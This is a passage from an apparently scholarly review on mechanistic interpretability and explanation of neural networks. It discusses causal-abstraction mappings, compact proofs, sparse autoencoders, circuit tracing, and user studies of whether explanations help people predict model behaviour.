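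For Geiger and colleagues, a good explanation predicts what the system will do in new situations. Suppose we explain a child's success at the task with shapes and faces by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect her to succeed with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, our explanation was wrong. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues on language models, which found that variables located with linear mappings help to predict whether a model will answer unfamiliar versions of a question correctly. One question was whether a price lay between two others, and a new version might give the prices in a different currency.

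This answers the most worrying of Sutter and colleagues' results, because the codebooks for untrained models failed on new names. But Geiger and colleagues weaken their own case when they add that even multi-layered networks could not learn the mappings. This was true of only one algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, but the mappings for the other algorithms were easy to learn. So we cannot rely on bad mappings being hard to find, and have to test them on new inputs.

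We also have to choose the new inputs. The mappings for untrained models did well on new sentences with familiar names, so a researcher who tested them only on such sentences would have accepted them. There is no general rule for how different the new inputs have to be. Geiger and colleagues say this depends on what we want the explanation for, and that the right restrictions on mappings may vary between tasks and types of system.

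Prediction can also be a reason to prefer an algorithm that fits imperfectly. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are equal, except that it treats one pair of different objects as equal. An algorithm that includes this exception would match the network exactly. But the simpler algorithm without it may better predict what the network does on new inputs, and it lets us describe the exception as a mistake.

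In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the bolder claim that a network which generalises already contains an explanation of its own outputs, and that researchers have to extract it. If we treat the network as an oracle, our only reason to believe its answers is that it has been right before. Looking inside also lets us examine how it reached them. They call the sequence of internal computations the *ur-explanation*, and hold that each model has only one. An explanation that is faithful in their sense has to match this sequence.

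If this is right, at most one of several conflicting algorithms can be the network's own. But comparing an algorithm's intermediate values with a network's activity requires a mapping between them, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible mapping can make almost any algorithm match. Without a mapping, only the network's own arithmetic is sure to match the activity exactly, and that arithmetic is unique but no easier to understand than the list of weights. So Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also needs a limit on mappings before we can use it to choose between algorithms.

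Nanda and colleagues' explanation did better because it allowed little freedom in the mapping. They claimed that certain directions in the network's activity follow sines and cosines at five particular frequencies. Anyone can check this against the weights, and five frequencies are too few to encode a lookup table of 12,769 entries.

### Explanations that shorten proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues propose another test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They use an explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of all possible inputs right, and judge the explanation by the proof's length and by how close the guaranteed share is to the actual share.

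Suppose a network has to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. We can prove exactly how accurate it is by running it on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. But suppose someone proposes that the network works by directing its attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. We could then check, for each pair of different numbers, that the larger attracts enough attention to outweigh the smaller, and for each number, that the network copies it correctly. There are only 2,016 pairs, so this proof is thousands of times shorter. If the explanation is wrong, the checks will fail and the proof will guarantee very little.

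Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers trained on tasks like this. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked, and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees. The test also detects codebooks, because a proof that relied on one would have to include it and so would be no shorter than checking every input.

The main difficulty was the small, patternless errors that an explanation leaves out. Suppose it ignores 100 minor influences, each of which can shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. They usually mostly cancel out, shifting the output by less than 0.2 in total, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 1. If the right answer normally leads by 0.5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof cannot guarantee this. A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that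 the explanation is wrong. Larger networks have more layers in which such errors can build up.

The test has also improved the explanation of modular addition. Researchers could say what the network's middle layer computes, but they could prove it only by trying every pair of numbers. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that seem to use the averaging method. They found that the layer's units act like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve, so they could calculate an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every pair.

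The test eliminates explanations that don't help shorten the proof, but more than one may remain, because two different explanations could lead to equally short proofs.

### Several explanations or none?

If several explanations pass every test, someone who thinks networks cannot be explained may say that none of them is the real one. Whether this follows depends on why several pass.

Some explanations describe the same thing in more or less detail. "It combines rough clues from several dials" and "it adds angles on five dials" can both be true, and the second gives more of the steps. Méloux and colleagues count only explanations that compete at the same level. Even for these, they note a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and few people conclude from this that physicists cannot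 explain why a pendulum swings.

A network may also have redundant parts. If either of a hospital's two generators could power the whole building, testing each alone would identify two "circuits" that keep the lights on. To learn which generator is running, we would have to switch one off and see what happened. The 85 circuits for exclusive or passed only the test of working alone. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring researchers to give causal reasons for leaving out the other parts of the network, which might eliminate many of the 85.

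Rival explanations sometimes disagree about a feature the network doesn't have. The network that adds three numbers at once fits both an algorithm that starts with the first two and one that starts with the last two. No experiment will show which is right, because the network has no order of addition. We can drop the claim about order and keep what the two algorithms share, that the network outputs the sum.

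If a mapping is flexible enough to match any algorithm to any network, a perfect match is not evidence for the algorithm being tested and does not explain the network. Researchers can check for this by trying the same mapping on an untrained network and on inputs that were not used to fit it.

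## Studies of large language models: can the relevant internal variables be isolated?

The researchers who found dials in the modular-addition networks knew what task those networks performed, so they could guess which variables to look for. A large language model writes about law, chemistry and football, and nobody has a list of the variables it uses. Researchers therefore have to discover the variables before they can test an explanation that uses them. Páez doubts that anyone can isolate the variables that matter inside a network, and that doubt is hardest to answer for language models.

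### More features than units

One unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, as units in image classifiers do, so the relevant variables may not be single units. Many researchers explain these mixed responses by *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a property of the text that the model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a city.

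Take a layer with only two units. Its activity is a pair of numbers, or a point in a plane. We can store three features in it by giving each one a direction, with 120° between them:

feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 2, the activity is (2, 0). To measure a feature, we multiply the activity by that feature's direction, number by number, and add the results. This gives 2 for feature 1 and −1 for each of the others. If we change negative results to zero, we get 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. The method also works when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present.

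Superposition works badly when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 both have a strength of 1, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each feature measures only 0.5. If all three features are equally strong, they cancel out and the activity is (0, 0), as if none were present. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that seldom occur together. It suits language because any one sentence is about very few of the things that people write about.

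In this layer, feature 1 raises the first unit and the other two lower it. Someone who studied only that unit would find that it responds to all three features, but could not tell feature 2 from feature 3.

Larger layers have much more room. A layer with 100 units has at most 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it has thousands that are nearly at right angles. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

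x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the layer's activity, each f is the direction of a feature, and each a is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of units. Some features may need more than one direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions evidence that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, arranges the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two directions.

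### Learning a dictionary

To find the directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activity. It has a dictionary, which is a long list of directions. Its encoder takes in the activity and gives each dictionary entry a strength, usually zero. Its decoder adds up the entries at those strengths to rebuild the activity. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

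loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity, the z's are the strengths, and λ sets the penalty for using entries.

In the two-unit layer, strengths of 2, 0 and 0 rebuild the activity (2, 0) exactly, but so do 3, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of the three features cancel. If λ is 0.1, the penalty makes the loss 0.2 for the correct strengths and 0.5 for the others, so training favours the correct ones. The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate strengths, because a strength of 1.95 instead of 2 gives a slightly lower loss, 0.1975. A newer design called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths.

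We chose the directions in this example ourselves, but in a real model they have to be learned in training, and nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Researchers interpret a dictionary entry afterwards, by reading the passages where it is most active or by asking a language model what those passages have in common. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders on a 768-unit layer of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, of which only about 35 to 44 were active at a time on average.

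Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain what Leask and colleagues call *canonical* units. These would be unique (there is only one correct list), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no item divides into smaller ones). Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that such a list might let people check safety properties, for instance that a model will never lie.

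### Finding features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activity out of features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together at a time. Then they trained four leading types of autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

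When all the features were equally common, three of the four types accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activity, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. Yet these three found almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3 of the 3,200. TopK, the fourth type, found 99.9%. In a more realistic test, where some features were much more common than others, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

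TopK's near-perfect score shows that the method can isolate overlapping features when the activity fits its assumptions. But nobody can supply the correct number of features for a real model. The failures would have gone unnoticed if Korznikov and colleagues had checked only how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activity. The bias towards common features is awkward for safety work, since an auditor may be looking for something that a model does very rarely.

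### Two runs, two dictionaries

If a model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features found by two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its directions were within about 45° of each other in both the encoder and the decoder. For Pythia 160M, a small open model, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, they shared only 30% of about 131,000.

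Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical autoencoder's dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single run therefore misses features that another run finds.

Earlier results had been more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to the seed, though it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and the older design with a penalty, which they also found to be more stable than TopK. Yet TopK was the best at finding features planted in artificial activity, so real activity may not fit the method's assumptions as neatly.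 Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the entries that fail to reappear. In their main experiment they trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. For each entry in one dictionary, they measured what share of the other 95 contained a close match. The average was about 75%, but few entries were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

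Removing some of the stable entries damaged the rebuilt activity, and GPT-2's predictions, far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. (Gerasimov and colleagues removed more unstable entries because those are active less often.) The unstable entries also tended to respond to spelling. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable entries and 11% of stable ones, whereas they used "phrase" for 4% of unstable entries and 32% of stable ones.

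The unstable entries seldom reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the layer's activity in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other northeast and northwest, and anyone can convert one set of measurements into the other. Many of the differences between dictionaries seem to be of this kind.

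This makes Paulo and Belrose's result less damaging, but it doesn't justify treating the unstable entries as variables. If two dictionaries describe a region with different axes, we can say the model uses the region, but we have no reason to say it uses one axis rather than another. The stable entries are better candidates. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries mostly from stable entries, and these reconstructed the activity about as well as ordinary dictionaries. But stability alone doesn't show that an entry corresponds to anything in the model, because autoencoders trained with the same loss may all share the same error.

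### No right size

Leask and colleagues found one such mistake by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They first added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If an entry repeats what the smaller dictionary already covers, the autoencoder rebuilds the activity less accurately because it counts the same thing twice. If the accuracy improves, the smaller dictionary was missing something. Small dictionaries are incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, including an entry for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary with 768.

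Large dictionaries have the opposite problem. A model might, for example, track three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, would need two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, would need only one. The penalty on active entries therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though the model has only six features.

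The same thing can happen in the two-unit layer. When features 1 and 2 are both present with a strength of 1, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), a vector of length 1. A dictionary with a fourth entry for this direction can rebuild the activity with one entry instead of two, which halves the penalty. Someone inspecting the trained dictionary could not tell from it that the fourth entry was a combination of features 1 and 2.

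Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in GPT-2 by training another autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a large dictionary. It described each entry as a sum of about four items from a list of 2,304. An entry for Albert Einstein split into items for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the split was incomplete, because the items accounted for only 55% of the variation among the entries.

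Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Failure to find atomic units does not rule out explanation, however. Physiologists, for example, explain circulation by what the heart does, even though the heart has parts.

The choice of dictionary does affect which what-if questions we can ask. With six entries, we can turn a blue square into a red one by changing only the colour. With nine, we have to switch off "blue square" and switch on "red square", so we cannot ask what happens if only the colour changes. If the model stores colour and shape separately, the six-entry description is closer to how it works. We would have to discover this by intervening on the model, because the training loss favours the nine-entry description.

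### Good descriptions of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often defend dictionary entries by pointing out how easy they are to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this defence on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some autoencoders on the ordinary models and others on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model describe each of 100 entries per autoencoder. To score a description, they showed the language model passages with certain words marked and asked which passages had the right words marked for that entry.

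For the largest model, the scores were much the same whether the weights were trained or random. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Scores fell to about the level of guessing only in a control where every occurrence of a word entered the model as new random noise.

A random network can get good scores because it still processes each word consistently. Every time "river" occurs, the network receives the same list of numbers and applies the same arithmetic to it, so an autoencoder can give the word an entry. The description "responds to the word 'river'" is then true and predicts the entry's activity, but it doesn't identify anything the network learned, because the network was never trained.

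Heap and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random models that the scores don't capture, in how many different words activate each entry. In trained models, entries in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as we would expect if the model were combining words into more abstract features. In random models, entries in later layers still responded to only one word or a few. So training does add something for autoencoders to find, but an easily described entry is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found it. The results from small untrained networks are a reason for the same caution about flexible mappings.

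Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Working with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they either fixed the dictionary at random directions, let each entry move at most about 37° from a random starting direction, or fixed the encoder at random. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on the usual tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the entries, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model.

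Part of the autoencoder was still trained in each case, so these results do not show that dictionaries are no better than chance. A trained encoder can activate an entry on every passage about courts even if the entry's direction is random, and the entry's description will then fit well. But Korznikov and colleagues are right that these tests are not enough to validate a dictionary. If the directions matter so little to the scores, high scores are not evidence that the model itself uses those directions.

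### A replacement for the model

To explain a model, we need to know how its variables affect one another as well as what they are. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made an ambitious attempt at this in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They replaced part of a language model with something easier to read and then studied the replacement. In the philosophers' terms, the replacement is an idealisation because it computes things differently from the original.

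In a typical transformer layer, attention moves information between words, and a block of ordinary units then processes the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues left the attention in place and replaced the blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time, but it predicts a block's output instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the block outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.

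With the largest transcoder in place, the 18-layer model's most likely next word matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test included only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the two would probably agree more often on ordinary text, which is full of easy words. But a model that disagrees with the original half the time on harder words is a poor substitute for it, and small errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

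Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. They hold the attention, and a step that rescales the activity, at their values in the original model, and add an error term to each block's output to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. The corrected version gives exactly the original's outputs on that prompt, but this is not evidence for the features, because the error terms would make any transcoder match, however bad.

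Suppose a block squares its input, but the transcoder has learned to double the input instead. For an input of 3, the block outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so adding an error term of 3 corrects the transcoder's output to 9. If we raise the input to 4 and keep the same error term, the corrected transcoder outputs 8 + 3 = 11, while the block outputs 16. The error term makes the outputs match for the input of 3, but the transcoder still doesn't square its input.

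Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare the corrected version to an approximation of a curve that is accurate only near one point. They test it by changing a feature's contribution in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as the replacement model predicts. They report that the results generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

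### Tracing an acronym

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". They drew a graph of the features active on this prompt, connecting two features wherever one directly raised or lowered the other. Because they had fixed the attention, a feature's input is the sum of its incoming connections.

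The graph shows three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features represent that the text is in an acronym and that the N is already there. "National" hardly contributes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which their method takes as given and so cannot explain.

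Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. This still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features and simplify further. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

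Other groups have since built their own versions. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, together with researchers from Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describe the results. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". It also used shortcuts from Dallas directly to Austin, so the explanation that it works out the state first is true but incomplete.

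In a small Llama model, researchers found features that track where clauses end. The model seems to use them when continuing ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The next words could be "he was arrested" if "the file" is what the suspect changed, or "was discarded" if "the file" begins a new clause. Altering these features changed how the model continued the sentence. This is better evidence than a readable graph because the researchers intervened on the proposed variable in the model itself.

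### When a trace is not an algorithm

Addition shows how a graph can be accurate for each prompt and still misleading about the model. Lindsey and colleagues mention evidence from Kantamneni and another researcher's group that language models place numbers on a helix, or coil, and add them by trigonometry, much as the small networks add with dials. Graphs for the same task instead contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, each responding to a particular combination of inputs.

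Lindsey and colleagues blame the way transcoders are trained. Training rewards them for preserving information with few active features, not for preserving the shape in which the model stores it, so a smooth coil can break into many separate pieces. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that each graph covers a single prompt. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. To discover a general method, researchers have to compare the graphs for many prompts and find what they have in common.

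If the helix account is correct, the lookup features are a false description of how the model adds, even though they give the right answers. The difference would matter for combinations of numbers absent from the training data, which a model might add correctly by trigonometry but could not look up in a table.

Physicists can say how wrong the ideal gas law becomes as a gas gets denser. Circuit tracing provides part of the equivalent knowledge about its own simplifications. Its error terms measure how much the features leave out on a given prompt, which is more than LIME's users learn from a chart of scores. Lindsey and colleagues admit that in many cases the errors are so prevalent that nobody can trace the important steps. Researchers also lack a rule for predicting how the errors will change on the next prompt.

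In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on controlled tasks, including completing code and matching nested brackets. They then simplified the models' internal representations with standard tools that reduce the number of dimensions or cluster similar states. When they ran the simplified versions, these matched the originals well on data like the training data but less well on data that differed from it systematically. In some cases the original performed well on the new data and the simplified version failed, while in others the simplified version did better.

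Suppose a model is trained on strings of brackets with no more than ten levels of nesting. We can merge all the internal states that matter only for deeper levels, and the simplified model will still give the same answers as the original on every training string. At the eleventh level their answers may differ, which a comparison on the training strings would not reveal. Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplification methods other than circuit tracing, so their results do not measure circuit tracing's errors. But they show that agreement under familiar conditions is not enough to establish that a simplified model will match the original under new ones.

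### Too complex to take apart?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think researchers should expect such disappointments. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour emerges from a huge number of interacting parts. They doubt that anyone can explain such a system in terms of its parts briefly enough for a person to understand. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many units that correspond to large-scale properties of a model's behaviour.

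This is a good argument against explaining a language model unit by unit, but it does not show that models have no variables worth isolating, and their own proposal depends on finding some. Meteorologists explain storms by fronts and differences in pressure, without following individual molecules. The disagreement is therefore more about where to look for such variables than about whether they exist.

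*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* raises the more serious worry that networks may lack distinct levels of this kind. In mature sciences, a question usually belongs to a particular level, such as atoms or cells. For a network, it is often unclear whether to attribute a behaviour to individual units, the interaction of layers, the training procedure or the data. The author, Timothy Nguyen, thinks networks may carry out computations that have no short description. The dictionary results fit this worry in one respect, since dictionaries of different sizes offer different units and the method doesn't determine which level is the proper one. But they don't establish that networks lack distinct levels, because the fault could lie with sparse autoencoders.

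Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the opposite conclusion from complexity. They argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex network as biologists study an organism, by dividing its behaviour into functions, finding the parts responsible for each, and then putting the parts back together to check the result.

Their main example is Chris Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The group found units that seemed to detect curves but might instead have been responding to certain curved objects. They tested the units on artificial images, and the units responded to curves whatever the colour or filling. They then traced the connections back through five layers and about 50,000 parameters, and found that early units detect simple edges, which later units combine into lines and then into curves. One member of the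 group used this account to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and it responded much like the original.

The hand-built detector is strong evidence because nobody could have set its weights by following an account that merely sounded right. Knowing what a model's parts do can also explain surprising failures. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which let them explain the mistake and predict others like it.

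Kästner and Crook use these cases to answer the objection from complexity. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but nobody needs to examine them one by one, because many parameters can belong to the same pattern and the same pattern can recur throughout a network. An explanation can also be useful without describing the network at the level of its parameters. They answer the worry that we may lack the concepts to describe what a network does by arguing that biologists have often had to invent new ones. Neuroscientists still do not understand the brain, but researchers who study artificial networks know every connection and can intervene however they like.

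These replies are good reasons to try, but the examples are easier to explain than most of what language models do. People already had the concept of a curve and could draw as many test images as they wanted. Even with complete access to a network, researchers don't know which of its countless combinations of units to intervene on. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve that problem. Kästner and Crook expect discoveries about one model to carry over to others, because systems that perform the same complex task efficiently should come to work in similar ways. That would greatly reduce the work, but the dispute over how small networks add shows how hard it can be to establish that systems work in similar ways.

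## Tests with people: do simplified explanations produce understanding?

Nobody has an explanation of a large language model that is both complete and short enough for a person to read. Páez and Fleisher think simpler, partly false explanations can help people understand a model. Researchers can test whether these explanations do so, but first they have to decide what counts as understanding.

### Understanding as an ability

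The philosopher Henk de Regt, whom Páez quotes, describes a student who can say that global warming is caused by rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. She knows the cause but doesn't understand why it has this effect. For that she needs a climate model that includes the greenhouse effect. De Regt thinks people show understanding through their skill in using what they know. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski describe this skill more specifically as the ability to tell "what would have happened if things had been different" and how to bring about a desired change.

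On this view, someone who understands the wind network can say that it will forecast 4 for readings of 2 and 6, and that raising the first reading to 6 would lower the forecast to 0.

These philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires truth. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that it does (that understanding is "factive"), so wrong what-if answers are a sign that someone does not understand. De Regt requires only that a theory be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the evidence. Páez sides with De Regt, partly because many what-if statements are impossible to verify. This reason is weak for trained models, which are usually easy to rerun on a changed input.

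*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two tests of understanding proposed by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In *forward simulation*, people predict a model's output for a given input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they change the input to get a different output. Researchers who study language models often show people one answer with its explanation and ask them to predict the answer to a related question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model's explanation that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. Anyone who relies on this explanation will expect the model to answer that starfish swim too, and will have been misled if it answers that they don't.

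Many developers of explanation methods never test them with people. Páez cites a 2021 survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, and only 36 of those papers included user studies.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether an image classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the classifier's results. For half of the participants, these examples also came with saliency maps, which colour the pixels that counted most for or against a label.

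People who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant. Both scores were below the 71% that anyone would have achieved by answering "yes" every time, since the classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

The maps did affect what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the classifier responded to. Among people who had maps, 84% of the features listed were things a map can highlight, such as legs and ears, compared with 55% among people without maps. But a map cannot show that the classifier missed a cat because the whole picture was too dark, or how far the score would fall if the ears were hidden.

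Rules might be easier to apply to new cases. Páez discusses an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) with a fictitious system that advised people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. The researchers showed 18 situations, each with the system's advice, to 45 people without diabetes. One group also received rules, such as how much planned exercise calls for a lower dose. Another group received examples of other situations, and a third received no explanation.

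Everyone then had to predict the advice in 30 new situations and identify the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were better at identifying the factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions. Each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The advice was also fairly intuitive, since people without explanations identified the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

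Páez treats the examples as counterfactuals and the rules as an alternative to them, although both contrasted the advice with the opposite advice. He concludes from such studies that people need to grasp how a model's features are connected. He also cites Buijsman's view that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation. The insulin experiment suggests that even giving people the generalisation may not be enough.

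### Catching a model's mistakes

Another option is to give people a model so simple that they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York, most of them with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the weight on each feature, while others saw only the predictions. For ten ordinary apartments, the two models gave the same rounded predictions, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

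People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as Alqaraawi and colleagues point out, working out a linear model's output takes only simple arithmetic. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights.

The researchers also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see this weight corrected the prediction less than people who could not, even though the weight could have helped them notice the problem. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average, had the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people too much to take in. In the last experiment, they told some participants that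 the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

Predicting a model's output and judging whether it is right are separate abilities. Someone could correctly calculate the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment and still fail to see that the price was absurd. To see that, they had to use a fact the model left out, that a third bathroom is worth little to someone with one bedroom.

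People in the saliency study also had trouble predicting the classifier's mistakes. They correctly predicted 79% of its correct detections, but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. They expected it to be right in 67% of cases, when it was right in 43%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they had not designed the study to compare these kinds of outcome. But the results suggest that people assumed the classifier would detect what they saw themselves, which is a poor way to predict its errors.

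Explanations may even make people less critical. In a second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues had the insulin system give wrong advice a third of the time. People who received explanations followed the advice more often than people who received none, including when it was wrong. They did not make significantly more correct decisions.

### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

If idealised explanations can produce understanding, people should still be able to understand a model when its explanation contains some errors. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people. They simulated a classifier that sorted graphs into two classes, so they knew exactly which part of each graph decided the result. As the explanation, they highlighted a part that overlapped with the deciding part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The graphs did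 not represent anything familiar, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, each person predicted the classifier's decisions for 20 more graphs.

People predicted less accurately when the highlighting had 70% overlap than when it had 100%, but they were no less accurate at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether small errors matter. Less accurate highlighting reduced the number of people who predicted well instead of making everyone slightly worse, which suggests that people either worked out the pattern or didn't.

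Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some of those who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the classifier had used, so they passed one test of understanding but failed another. They may have found a pattern that usually occurred with the right one, much as a classifier can learn a shortcut. To find out, researchers would have to show them graphs that contained one pattern without the other.

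### Feeling that one understands

Many studies ask people how well they understand a model, but a person's rating may have little to do with how well they can predict its output. In the first insulin experiment, people who received rules rated their understanding of the system higher than people who received no explanation did. Across all participants, the correlation between these ratings and correct predictions was practically zero (−0.007). In the saliency study, by contrast, the maps slightly improved people's predictions without making people more confident.

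Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a larger gap with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

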